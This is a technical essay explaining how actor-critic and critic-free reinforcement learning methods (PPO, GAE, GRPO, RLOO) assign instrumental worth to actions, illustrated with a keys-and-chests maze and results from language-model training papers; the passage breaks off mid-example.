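# Where instrumental worth resides when a trained policy has no critic

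## Policies, critics and instrumental worth

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment returns a number (the reward) and a new state. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring more reward. Researchers long applied the method mainly to games and control problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant method for training pretrained language models to reason in *Unlocking the Critic*.

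Many of the actions an agent has to learn bring no immediate reward. For example, an agent may be rewarded for opening a chest but not for picking up the key that opens it. The key has instrumental worth, meaning worth that comes only from the reward it leads to later. Some training methods explicitly estimate this worth with a component called the critic, which engineers usually discard after training. Other methods, now common for language models, never build a critic. The trained agent picks up keys in both cases, so something in it must serve the function that the key's estimated worth served during training. It is much less clear what that something is, or how much information it retains about the key's purpose.

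### Value, advantage and the actor-critic loop

The policy, or actor, is the part of the agent that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The agent needs only the policy to act. The return, G, is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode (one complete run of the task). Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the formulas below omit.

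The value of a state is the return to expect from it when the policy makes all the remaining choices:

V(s) = E[G | s]

The value of an action fixes the first choice and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

The advantage is the difference between the two, or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The example here is a simplified variant of Keys and Chests, a maze game that researchers have used to study trained agents. At the start, the agent either takes a key or skips it. It then reaches a chest, which it either opens or leaves, and the episode ends. Opening the chest with the key gives a reward of 1. Everything else, including taking the key, gives 0. There are three states: "start", "chest with key" and "chest without key".

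Suppose that before training, the policy picks each action half the time. It earns 1 on half of its visits to "chest with key", so V is 0.5 there. V is 0 at "chest without key" and 0.25 at the start. After training, the policy always takes the key and opens the chest. V is then 1 at the start, 1 at "chest with key" and still 0 at "chest without key".

| State and action | Q before | A before | Q after | A after |
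|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take the key | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Start: skip the key | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Chest with key: open | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Chest with key: leave | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Chest without key: open or leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instrumental worth of holding the key is the difference in value between the two chest states, which is 1 after training. The advantage of taking the key ends at 0, because advantage compares an action with what the policy already does, and the policy already takes the key every time. A useful action can therefore have a large advantage before the policy adopts it, but it has none once the policy always takes it.

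The simplest way to train a policy is to raise the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed. This works on average but is noisy, because one lucky episode raises the probability of every action in it. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference level for the state, from the return. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities must sum to 1 and a uniform push on them cancels out. V(s) is a natural baseline, and the return minus V(s) estimates the advantage. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists several such weightings, all with the same expected update but different amounts of noise.

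V is unknown at the outset, so an actor-critic method learns it alongside the policy. The critic is that learned estimate. The policy acts for a while, and the critic assigns a value to each state along the way. In the one-step version of the method, each action then receives the score

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. A positive score raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it. The same number corrects the critic, by moving V(s) towards r + V(s′). In the untrained example, taking the key scores 0 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is exactly its advantage, before the agent has touched the chest. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

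For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. When the only reward is a score for the finished answer, the return G from every point in the answer equals that score. *EVPO* (2026), a paper on when critics help in this kind of training, shows that without discounting the advantage estimate can then reduce to G − V(s), with no bootstrapping. If the score is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, an ideal critic gives the probability that the unfinished answer will turn out correct, as Li and colleagues point out. Each V in the key-and-chest table is likewise the chance that the episode ends with an opened chest and a reward.

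A critic is different from a reward model, a network that scores finished answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Engineers hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic has to keep changing because it estimates the return under the current policy, which changes during training. In the example, V at "chest with key" rose from 0.5 to 1 although the reward rule stayed the same.

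### What engineers delete when they deploy the policy

In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the policy does not use the critic to choose actions, so engineers can remove the critic without changing any action probabilities. What the agent loses depends on how they built the critic.

A critic can be a separate network. *T1* (2026), a report on training a language model for long tasks at a computer terminal, describes a critic that is a second full-size copy of a 122-billion-parameter architecture, with the layer that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single number. Deleting this critic removes the entire network, including any internal features it had developed for predicting reward.

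Those features may have no duplicate in the policy. Garcin and McInroe (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the actor and critic specialise when they have separate networks. The actor's representation tended to hold information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's encoded value and how the environment changes. Their agents learned from streams of high-dimensional observations, so the result may not hold for language models, but it gives some reason to think that deleting a critic removes information the policy lacks.

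How much information about instrumental worth is lost when a critic is discarded also depends on how good the critic was. A standard measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for. A perfect critic scores 1, a constant guess scores 0, and a critic that adds noise scores below 0. In the *T1* project, a critic without its own prior training phase started at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. A critic with such a phase settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Discarding the first critic early in its run would lose almost no information about instrumental worth.

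The other option is a value head, a small extra output on the network that also computes the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form,

V(s) = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that the shared network computes for the current position, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. If h has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,097 parameters. Deleting it removes only those. The shared layers stay, and value prediction has usually helped to shape them. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for instance, trains a policy and its value head on one combined loss, the policy loss plus a multiple of the value loss. Unless engineers block it, the value part of such a loss also adjusts the shared layers, in whatever direction makes V easier to read from h. The deployed policy may then still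 compute something close to V with nothing left to read it out.

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested an intermediate design that kept one frozen base model in memory and added two small sets of trainable weights, one for the actor and one for the critic. Removing the critic's set leaves a policy whose weights the critic's training did not change, although the frozen base had earlier learned both to write answers and to score them. When a single set did both jobs, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 46.5% across four datasets, with GPT-4 as judge, against 55.5% with two sets. They suspect that merging the sets made an already unstable algorithm worse, but they did not test that explanation. The result suggests that acting well and predicting reward place somewhat different demands on the same weights.

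### Worth in a state, disposition in an action

With the critic gone, the simplest possible policy is a table with one number, a preference, for each action in each state. The higher an action's preference, the more likely the agent is to take it (the probability is proportional to e raised to the preference). If training has left "take the key" at +3 and "skip the key" at −3, the agent takes the key more than 99% of the time. The table holds a disposition, a stable tendency to take a kind of action in a kind of situation, but no number for how good it is to be at the chest with a key in hand.

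Suppose a tunnel is added that leads from the start straight to "chest with key". An agent that has kept its critic and also has a one-step model (a predictor of where each action leads) can score the tunnel before using it, by adding the immediate reward to the value of the place it reaches. Taking the key scores 0 + 1, the tunnel scores 0 + 1 and skipping the key scores 0 + 0. The tunnel and the practised route score the same, so the agent may use either. If the key is then removed from its usual place, the practised route ends at "chest without key" and its score drops to 0, so the agent takes the tunnel every time. This requires no further training, only an accurate model and the stored value of 1 for "chest with key".

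The table has no entry for the tunnel. If a new entry starts at 0, the agent enters the tunnel about 5% of the time and reaches for the key about 95% of the time, whether or not the key is still there. A useless tunnel leading to "chest without key" would get the same 5%, because training credited the reward to the action of taking the key rather than to a state that a new route could also reach.

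In the first agent the worth belongs to a state, so any new route to that state gains it too, whereas in the second agent only the practised route benefits. This difference depends on the model as well as the critic, because without the model the first agent could not apply the critic to a tunnel it has never entered. The policy of an ordinary actor-critic agent does not use the critic when acting, so even with a perfect critic the agent would treat the tunnel just as the table does.

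Most of the difficulty arises because a real policy is a neural network rather than a table. A network computes its preferences from features of the situation. If one of those features represents "this leads to having the key", the network could favour the tunnel the first time it appears, without a critic. If its features capture only how the key looks on its hook, the network will behave like the table. The training method does not determine which kind of feature a given network learns.

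### What a single value leaves out

Storing worth in a state also has a weakness, because the stored value doesn't include a record of which reward it came from. If somebody empties the chest without the agent's knowledge, V at "chest with key" stays at 1 until new experience lowers it, so the agent with the critic and the one-step model still heads down the tunnel.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give a short proof that the value of a state does not determine which path the agent expects to follow from it. In their example, a first choice leads to one of two states, and the best next action from each pays 2, so the value of the starting position is 2 on either path. The same holds in the key-and-chest example if the key also fits a cabinet that pays 1 and there is time to open only one of the two. The value of holding the key is then 1 whether the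 policy goes on to open the chest or the cabinet.

Yau and colleagues keep a second record during training. For each state and action, it stores how often the agent should expect to visit every later state and action, and the learning rule updates it in step with the values. Multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing gives back the original value, itemised by source. For tables that start at zero, the match is exact throughout training. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, though the researchers report that the method still works well in practice. They rule out reconstructing the record afterwards from the values alone.

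The proof relies on ties between equally good policies and covers only what can be inferred from a value alone. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can run the agent and see which lock it opens. Yau and colleagues reply that such a run shows what the agent does now, which can differ from the experience that produced its values. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its record showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early.

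Part of the provenance is therefore already missing while the critic is still in place, so removing the critic does not cause that loss. Deleting a critic does remove its values of 1 at "chest with key" and 0 at "chest without key", but what other trace of the key's worth is lost with them? And if training never used a critic, did anything equivalent to those two values ever form? Group-relative optimization, for example, uses the average result of several attempts at the same prompt as its baseline. That average is in effect an estimate of V at the start, and the method supplies no estimate for the chest. Any estimate of the value of being at the chest with the key would have to form inside the policy itself.

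## How a critic's values shape the policy

A critic affects the policy through the scores that training gives to actions. Each score combines the critic's estimates with the reward the agent received. A setting called λ (lambda) controls the mix, and therefore how much the critic's estimate of the worth of a key, or of any other useful means, affects the policy's training.

### One update, step by step

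An update starts with a batch of recorded episodes. Each action gets the one-step score from the previous section, δ = r + V(s′) − V(s), called the temporal-difference error because it compares predictions made one step apart.

Take the key-and-chest agent before training, when it picks each action half the time, and give it an accurate critic. V is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 at "chest with key" and 0 at "chest without key". Suppose that in one episode the agent takes the key and then leaves the chest shut, so that it earns nothing. The scores are

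take the key: 0 + 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4

leave the chest: 0 + 0 − 1/2 = −1/2

The critic's estimate of a state's value itself acts as a reward for reaching that state. Reaching "chest with key" gave the agent 1/4 regardless of what it did next. So even after an episode in which the key brought no reward, the agent becomes more likely to take the key, and the update penalizes only leaving the chest.

The policy step turns these scores into changes in the weights:

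change in weights = learning rate × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action, A is its score, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. If the policy is a table of preferences and the learning rate is 1, the score of +1/4 raises the preference for taking the key by 1/8 and lowers the one for skipping it by 1/8. The probability of taking the key rises from 50% to about 56%.

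Most language-model projects that use a critic take this step with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far one batch can move the policy. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. An action with a positive score gains nothing further once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old one. For the key, that limit is 60%.

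The critic learns from the same episode. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers V at "chest with key" from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises V at the start from 0.25 to 0.275. The next time the agent takes the key, the score is 0.45 − 0.275 = 0.175 instead of 0.25. Two thirds of that drop comes from the shut chest, which affected the key's score only through the critic.

### How much of the score comes from the critic

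With one-step scores and a reward only at the end, the critic's values alone determine the score of every action except the last, so errors in those values distort what the policy learns. If V starts at 0 everywhere, taking the key scores 0, and the policy learns nothing about keys until the critic has raised the value of holding one. If the critic wrongly assigns 1 to "chest without key", the policy learns to skip the key.

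Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a way to bring in the later rewards. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the one-step scores that follow an action and shrinks each by a further factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1:

A = δ(now) + λ δ(next) + λ² δ(the one after) + …

In the maze, the first action has only one later score to add, and the sum rearranges to

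A = (1 − λ) V(chest state) + λ × (reward at the chest) − V(start)

The first two terms are a weighted average of what the critic predicted and what the agent received, and the last term is a baseline. The table gives the score for taking the key in each of the two kinds of episode.

| λ | Agent then opens the chest | Agent then leaves it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
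| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.95 | +0.725 | −0.225 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Unless the critic is accurate, λ changes what the policy learns as well as how noisy the updates are. At λ = 1 the value of the chest state drops out of the formula, so overrating "chest without key" no longer distorts what the policy learns about the key. The policy learns from the actual return, and the critic supplies only the baseline. Schulman and colleagues show that the average update at λ = 1 is correct however bad the critic is, whereas a lower λ biases it if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias the worse problem because more data reduces noise but not bias.

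They also offer an interpretation of why estimated worth can act as a reward. Each δ is the ordinary reward plus the rise in V from one state to the next. An older result on "reward shaping" shows that adding such rises to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that later gains and losses count in full. Lowering λ breaks that condition, because the agent then gets full credit for the 1/4 it gained by reaching "chest with key" but is penalized for only a fraction λ of the 1/2 it lost by leaving the chest shut.

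In the maze the reward comes one step after the key, so λ = 0.95 gives it 95% of the weight. Language models write answers of thousands of tokens, and a final reward that arrives n steps after an action has a weight of λⁿ. Yue, Yuan and colleagues point out in *VAPO* (2025) that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, so for a token 100 steps before the end, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6%. The critic's predictions for the tokens in between have the other 99.4%, and more than half of the total weight falls on predictions for the next 14 tokens.

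Whether the policy learns only from the critic depends on λ and on a token's distance from the reward. It does in one-step methods when the reward comes at the end, but not at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, the policy learns almost only from the critic except on the last few tokens of a long answer.

The effect of this reliance shows up in experiments. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with group-relative optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. They model how closely an update points in the right direction as roughly

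c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of episodes in the batch, ν measures noise, and c is how well the method's average update lines up with the true one. A larger batch shrinks the noise term but cannot lift the result above c, and an inaccurate critic lowers c whenever λ is below 1. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, PPO led at small batch sizes. A version of PPO that gave the final reward a weight of only 0.000045 at the first token fell behind GRPO from batches of about 1,000 answers upwards. A version that gave it a weight of about 0.5 finished level with GRPO. The formula applies most directly to their simpler control tasks, but the language-model results fit the same pattern.

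### Where a language model's critic gets its values

The critic in PPO training is typically a copy of the language model with a value head (*Le Critique*, 2026), and it outputs a value at every token. Those values should change most at the few points that decide the outcome. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of a correct answer after each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and most steps barely changed it. In one solution, a single step played the same role as picking up the key. It supplied the insight, and the model always finished correctly from there.

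The copy needs starting weights, and a common choice was to take them from the reward model, since both networks read text and output one number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this choice can ruin training on long answers. A reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off earlier. Used as a critic, it outputs values that rise as the answer gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Each rise counts as a gain, and early tokens are credited with more of these gains because more rises follow them. If V rises by 0.001 per token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end is credited with about 0.02, while a token with ten rises still ahead of it is credited with about 0.008. The policy came to favour early tokens over late ones, and its answers shrank until it stopped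 reasoning at length. The researchers' answer checker was unlikely to prefer short answers, so they attribute the collapse to the critic's values.

Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to PPO. It first trains the critic alone on answers from a fixed policy, using the actual final scores as targets. It then uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic keeps λ = 1, so the final score counts in full toward its training target at every token, while the policy uses a lower λ to reduce noise. With a 32-billion-parameter model and answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. GRPO scored 35.8% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%.

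The policy scored 41.9% when its λ was 0.99 and 29.4% when it was 1. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the policy learned the early part of a long answer almost entirely from the critic's values. In this case at least, the critic's intermediate values contained useful information about which steps help.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's updates. Their derivation cancels the value of the current state, but the values of later states remain whenever λ is below 1, so the critic still has to be accurate.

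The VAPO project, from the same company, ByteDance, added a λ that grows with the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. The final reward then fades more slowly, but very little of it reaches the beginning of the answer. Under an approximation from Wei and colleagues, its weight at the first token of a long answer is about two billionths, whatever the length. The reward outweighs the critic's predictions only in roughly the last 3.5% of the answer. The policy therefore learns about its earlier tokens mostly through the critic, which itself learns from the actual scores.

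*VAPO* reached 60% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 50% for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. The score fell to 11% without the critic's own training phase, 33% without the separate λ settings, and 45% without the length adjustment. The lead over DAPO does not isolate the value of having a critic, because VAPO combined seven changes, some of them unrelated to the critic. The fall to 11% is clearer evidence of the critic's influence, since it shows that a policy that relies on a badly prepared critic can do far worse than one trained without a critic.

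Other groups avoid the risk by setting λ = 1. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used plain PPO with no discounting and a separate critic with a randomly initialized value head. The policy learned faster and more steadily at λ = 1 than at 0.95. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47.0% for a critic-free model built on the same base, which needed ten times as many training steps.

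This appears to contradict the VC-PPO result, in which a λ just below 1 worked best. The likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues had trained their critic before policy training began, while Hu and colleagues had not. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) fits this explanation. Its policy and critic learned together from the first step, and lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 made training unstable. None of these experiments varied both λ and whether the critic was trained beforehand in a way that would settle the question.

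*ChatR1* (2025), which also sets λ to 1, notes that this brings PPO close to REINFORCE, the basic method that learns from whole returns. A review, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), says that every existing actor-critic method for language models uses the critic only to reduce noise. This is accurate for Open-Reasoner-Zero but understates the critic's role in VAPO, where the critic's predictions almost entirely replace the final reward for most of the answer.

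### How accurate these critics are

To measure a critic's accuracy, researchers can restart the language model many times from an unfinished answer and compare the critic's prediction with how often the model succeeds. Kazemnejad and colleagues restarted a 7-billion-parameter model 256 times from each reasoning step, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the measured success rate. The PPO critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% over training. In a harder test, the model wrote five possible next steps from the same point, and the critic had to give its highest value to the best one. The critic performed close to chance (20%) for most of training.

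The same critic looked good by the usual measure, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can achieve this by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, or by detecting that an answer has gone badly wrong, because such differences account for much of the variation in scores. Choosing between five next steps requires it to detect the much smaller differences within one answer that reveal instrumental worth.

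Kazemnejad and colleagues responded by replacing the critic with sampling. Their method, VinePPO, restarts the model from each step nine times by default and uses the average score of those attempts as the step's value. Its estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. The models were small by current standards, and critic training has changed considerably since 2024.

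The weakness has persisted despite those changes. The critic trained for *Unlocking the Critic* gave a correct answer a higher value than an incorrect one in 91–96% of random pairs. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that, within individual answers, the measured chance of success often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's values stayed nearly flat, and sometimes those values moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening.

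Part of the cause lies in the training targets. When only the final answer earns a score R, the critic's target at every token of that answer is R. For one answer, the average squared error of the predictions then splits into two parts:

average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the answer

Reducing the second part means making the values more alike. The maze has the same feature. An episode that ends with an opened chest gives a target of 1 at both the start and the chest, and any other episode gives 0 at both. The correct values of 1/4 and 1/2 emerge only as averages over many episodes. A table reaches these values because the agent visits the same states repeatedly. A language model rarely produces the same long text twice, so its critic has to infer differences in value from similar texts. Li, Yan and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that neighbouring tokens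 produce nearly identical updates.

They then trained the critic on only three or four well-spaced points in each answer. The critic's error, measured at three points along the answer, fell by 11% to 36%. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on three randomly placed points gave the smaller model 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points does not help by itself. Their analysis concerns PPO at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. The gains suggest that the critic's accuracy can matter a good deal even in this case, because a poor baseline adds noise to every update.

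Other projects have changed how the critic learns or what input it gets. *T1* raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times on a 27-billion-parameter model, and explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11. *Le Critique* gives the critic information that the policy lacks, such as a reference solution. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that critics that generate text improve more with model size than conventional critics do. These changes all aim to improve the critic's values, but the policy still receives only the scores computed from those values.

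### What reaches the policy

Suppose the maze gives an extra reward of 5 at the end of every episode, whatever the agent does. Before training, V is then 5.25 at the start, 5.5 at "chest with key" and 5 at "chest without key". Taking the key still has an advantage of 5.5 − 5.25 = +0.25, and the average update is the same as before, so the higher values don't systematically change the policy.

Any other amount b(s) that is equal for all actions in a state cancels out of the average update just as a baseline does:

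Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0

Li, Yan and colleagues caution that this cancellation is exact only on average. In a finite batch, some of b(s) remains as noise. When PPO takes several steps on one batch, an error in V can also flip the sign of an advantage or change which actions reach the limit on ρ. These effects alter the policy, but there is no obvious way to recover V from it.

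The updates may not even reflect the size of the differences. Open-Reasoner-Zero, like many PPO projects, rescales the advantages in each batch to a common spread. With that rescaling, a chest worth 10 produces the same updates as a chest worth 1.

The critic's values reach the policy only as comparisons between actions available in the same state. At the start, taking the key has a Q of 1/2 and skipping it has a Q of 0, so the key's worth makes the policy more likely to take it there. At "chest with key", the policy learns only that opening beats leaving. Suppose instead that a coin flip determines whether the agent arrives at the chest with the key. The critic still learns that one chest state is worth 1/2 and the other 0. But no choice by the agent led to one or the other, so no update compares them, and a policy with its own network gets no training signal that holding the key is better.

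## Training without a learned critic

Without a critic, the scores that training gives to actions have to come from the returns themselves. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, does this in the simplest way. It keeps the policy update from the previous section and scores every action by the return G minus a baseline b:

A = G − b

The main design choice is how to set b. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value of the starting state is close to the best choice for reducing noise. That value is unknown in advance, so critic-free methods for language models usually estimate it by having the model answer the same prompt several times.

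### From REINFORCE to group-relative optimization

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to a prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) sets out:

A(i) = R(i) − average of the other k − 1 rewards

RLOO treats the whole answer as one action. In practice this means that every token receives the same score, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

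∇ log π(answer | prompt) = Σ ∇ log π(token | text so far)

*Back to Basics* (2024) compared plain REINFORCE and RLOO with PPO for training from human preferences. Both methods beat PPO, with REINFORCE ahead by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and model. The paper concludes that PPO is needlessly complicated for a model that pretraining has already made competent.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

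A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

GRPO then uses these scores in PPO's clipped objective. It also divides each answer's total by the answer's length, and often adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Suppose the untrained key-and-chest agent makes four attempts at the maze and opens the chest with the key in one of them. The mean reward is 1/4.

| Method | Score in the successful attempt | Score in each failed attempt |
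|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The first two rows differ only by a factor of 4/3, or n/(n − 1) for a group of n attempts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that the learning rate can absorb this factor. No single learning rate can absorb division by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt.

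After the four attempts, training computes this mean as its estimate of V at the start, uses it for that batch and discards it. When the same prompt comes up again, training computes a new mean from new attempts. The estimate is also rough. At a true success rate of 1/4, the mean of four attempts is typically off by about 0.22, and the mean of 16 by about 0.11. At that rate, all the attempts earn the same reward in 32% of groups of four, so every score is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

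Larger groups give a better baseline but leave room for fewer prompts in a batch of fixed size. Choi and colleagues compared batches with one attempt per prompt to batches of the same size with eight attempts per prompt, using equally good baselines in both cases. Eight attempts per prompt consistently produced noisier updates, especially when the prompts covered several subjects. Their method avoids large groups by estimating the baseline from the policy's internal activations.

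Another way to avoid large groups is to keep a running estimate for each prompt. The simplest such tracker moves a stored number v a small step towards each new reward:

v ← v + η (R − v)

where η is a small step size. Choi and colleagues object that collecting enough attempts for every prompt, and again for every new model, is too expensive with a large set of prompts. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the company Moonshot AI, track a success rate per problem for a different purpose: the model practises more often on problems it tends to fail. A tracker does store a value after the update, but it stores it in a table outside the network and only for the start of the maze. Neither chest state has an entry.

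### What open models use in 2026

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO removes the critic, which is typically as large as the policy. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning performance with GRPO. The reasons they gave were memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents as well.

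Many developers use a modified version of GRPO. *APPO* (2026) lists several, including ByteDance's DAPO and CISPO, which MiniMax proposed in its M1 project. DAPO replaces groups whose attempts all earned the same reward, a step called dynamic sampling, and sets different upper and lower clipping limits. These variants mostly change the sampling or the clipping and keep the group baseline. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cautions against attributing too much of the success to that baseline, since REINFORCE and PPO also work unexpectedly well on language models.

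Learned critics have returned mainly for long, multi-step tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, gives three reasons for choosing PPO over GRPO. The software around the model often splits one working session into several training samples with different beginnings, which makes it hard to define a group of comparable attempts. A critic can also use information that the policy lacks, such as test results. Finally, a critic lets training penalize one bad tool call rather than the entire session. Kuaishou's engineers still discard the critic before deployment.

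The comparison by Wei and colleagues partly supports this choice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, with a single training run per setting, and GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch they tried, about 2,000 attempts. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched lightly bootstrapped PPO at a batch size between 256 and about 1,000 attempts. They also found that a critic is mostly worth using when computing power is scarce, because GRPO needs less computation once the batches are large enough for it to match PPO.

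Other projects look for something between a critic and a group mean. *SAPO* (2026) combines the policy, state value and action value in one model and needs only one attempt per prompt. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods for dividing credit among the steps of a language model's work.

### The key with a baseline of 1/4

Take the untrained agent again and set the baseline to its exact value at the start, 1/4. Taking the key then scores +3/4 if the agent goes on to open the chest and −1/4 if it leaves the chest shut, just as with an exact critic at λ = 1. The two kinds of episode are equally common, so the average is

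1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × (−1/4) = 1/4

This is the same push towards the key that an exact one-step critic gives in every episode.

At "chest with key" the critic-free scores no longer match those of a critic at λ = 1. The critic's baseline there is 1/2, so opening the chest scores +1/2 and leaving it scores −1/2. Critic-free training still subtracts 1/4, so the scores are +3/4 and −1/4. The average update depends only on the gap between the two actions' scores, which is 1 in both cases.

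This equality holds only if the episodes come from the policy that training is updating. If they come from an older policy that rarely opened chests, the returns will underestimate the key's value to the current policy.

The baseline must also be independent of the action it helps to score. A group mean breaks this rule slightly, because it includes each attempt's own reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the only effect is a change of scale. With groups of four, the average push towards the key is 3/16 instead of 1/4.

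A larger violation is possible in the KAT-Coder-V2.5 project, whose critic may be given information about whether the session eventually passed its tests. In the maze, such a critic could assign 1 to every state of a successful episode and 0 to every state of a failed one. All scores would then be 0, and the policy would learn nothing. The project's reward rose steadily, so its critic evidently did not fit the outcomes that closely, but its baseline is no longer mathematically guaranteed to cancel out.

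The equality also assumes no clipping and no division by length or standard deviation. Language-model training usually breaks at least one of these conditions. Wei and colleagues list reused samples, averaging over tokens and the optimizer's rescaling as reasons their analysis applies less directly to language models than to simple control tasks.

Even when the two methods agree on average, they can change the policy in opposite directions after a single episode. When the agent takes the key but leaves the chest shut, the one-step critic raises the probability of taking the key from 50% to about 56%, while critic-free training with the same learning rate lowers it to about 44%. Without a critic, an attempt makes taking the key more likely only if it ended with the chest open. Credit therefore depends more directly on the outcome than it does with a one-step critic, although critic-free training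 stores no value for holding the key.

The difference would matter if somebody emptied the chest during training. A one-step critic would keep rewarding the agent for taking the key until the critic's value estimates fell. With a group baseline, every attempt would earn 0 from then on, so every score relative to the baseline would also be 0. Training would immediately stop strengthening the policy's tendency to take the key, but would not weaken it unless taking the key reduced the reward.

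### One score for every token

When every action is scored by the outcome, actions that had no influence on the outcome receive the same score as those that caused it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of GRPO on long tasks, because a single score per attempt cannot separate critical actions from irrelevant ones.

Suppose there is a lamp between the key and the chest. The agent switches it on half the time, and the lamp has no effect on the reward. An exact one-step critic gives the lamp a score of 0 every time, because V is the same before and after. Critic-free training gives it +3/4 in a successful attempt, exactly what opening the chest gets. Over many attempts these scores cancel, since one attempt in four succeeds:

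1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × (−1/4) = 0

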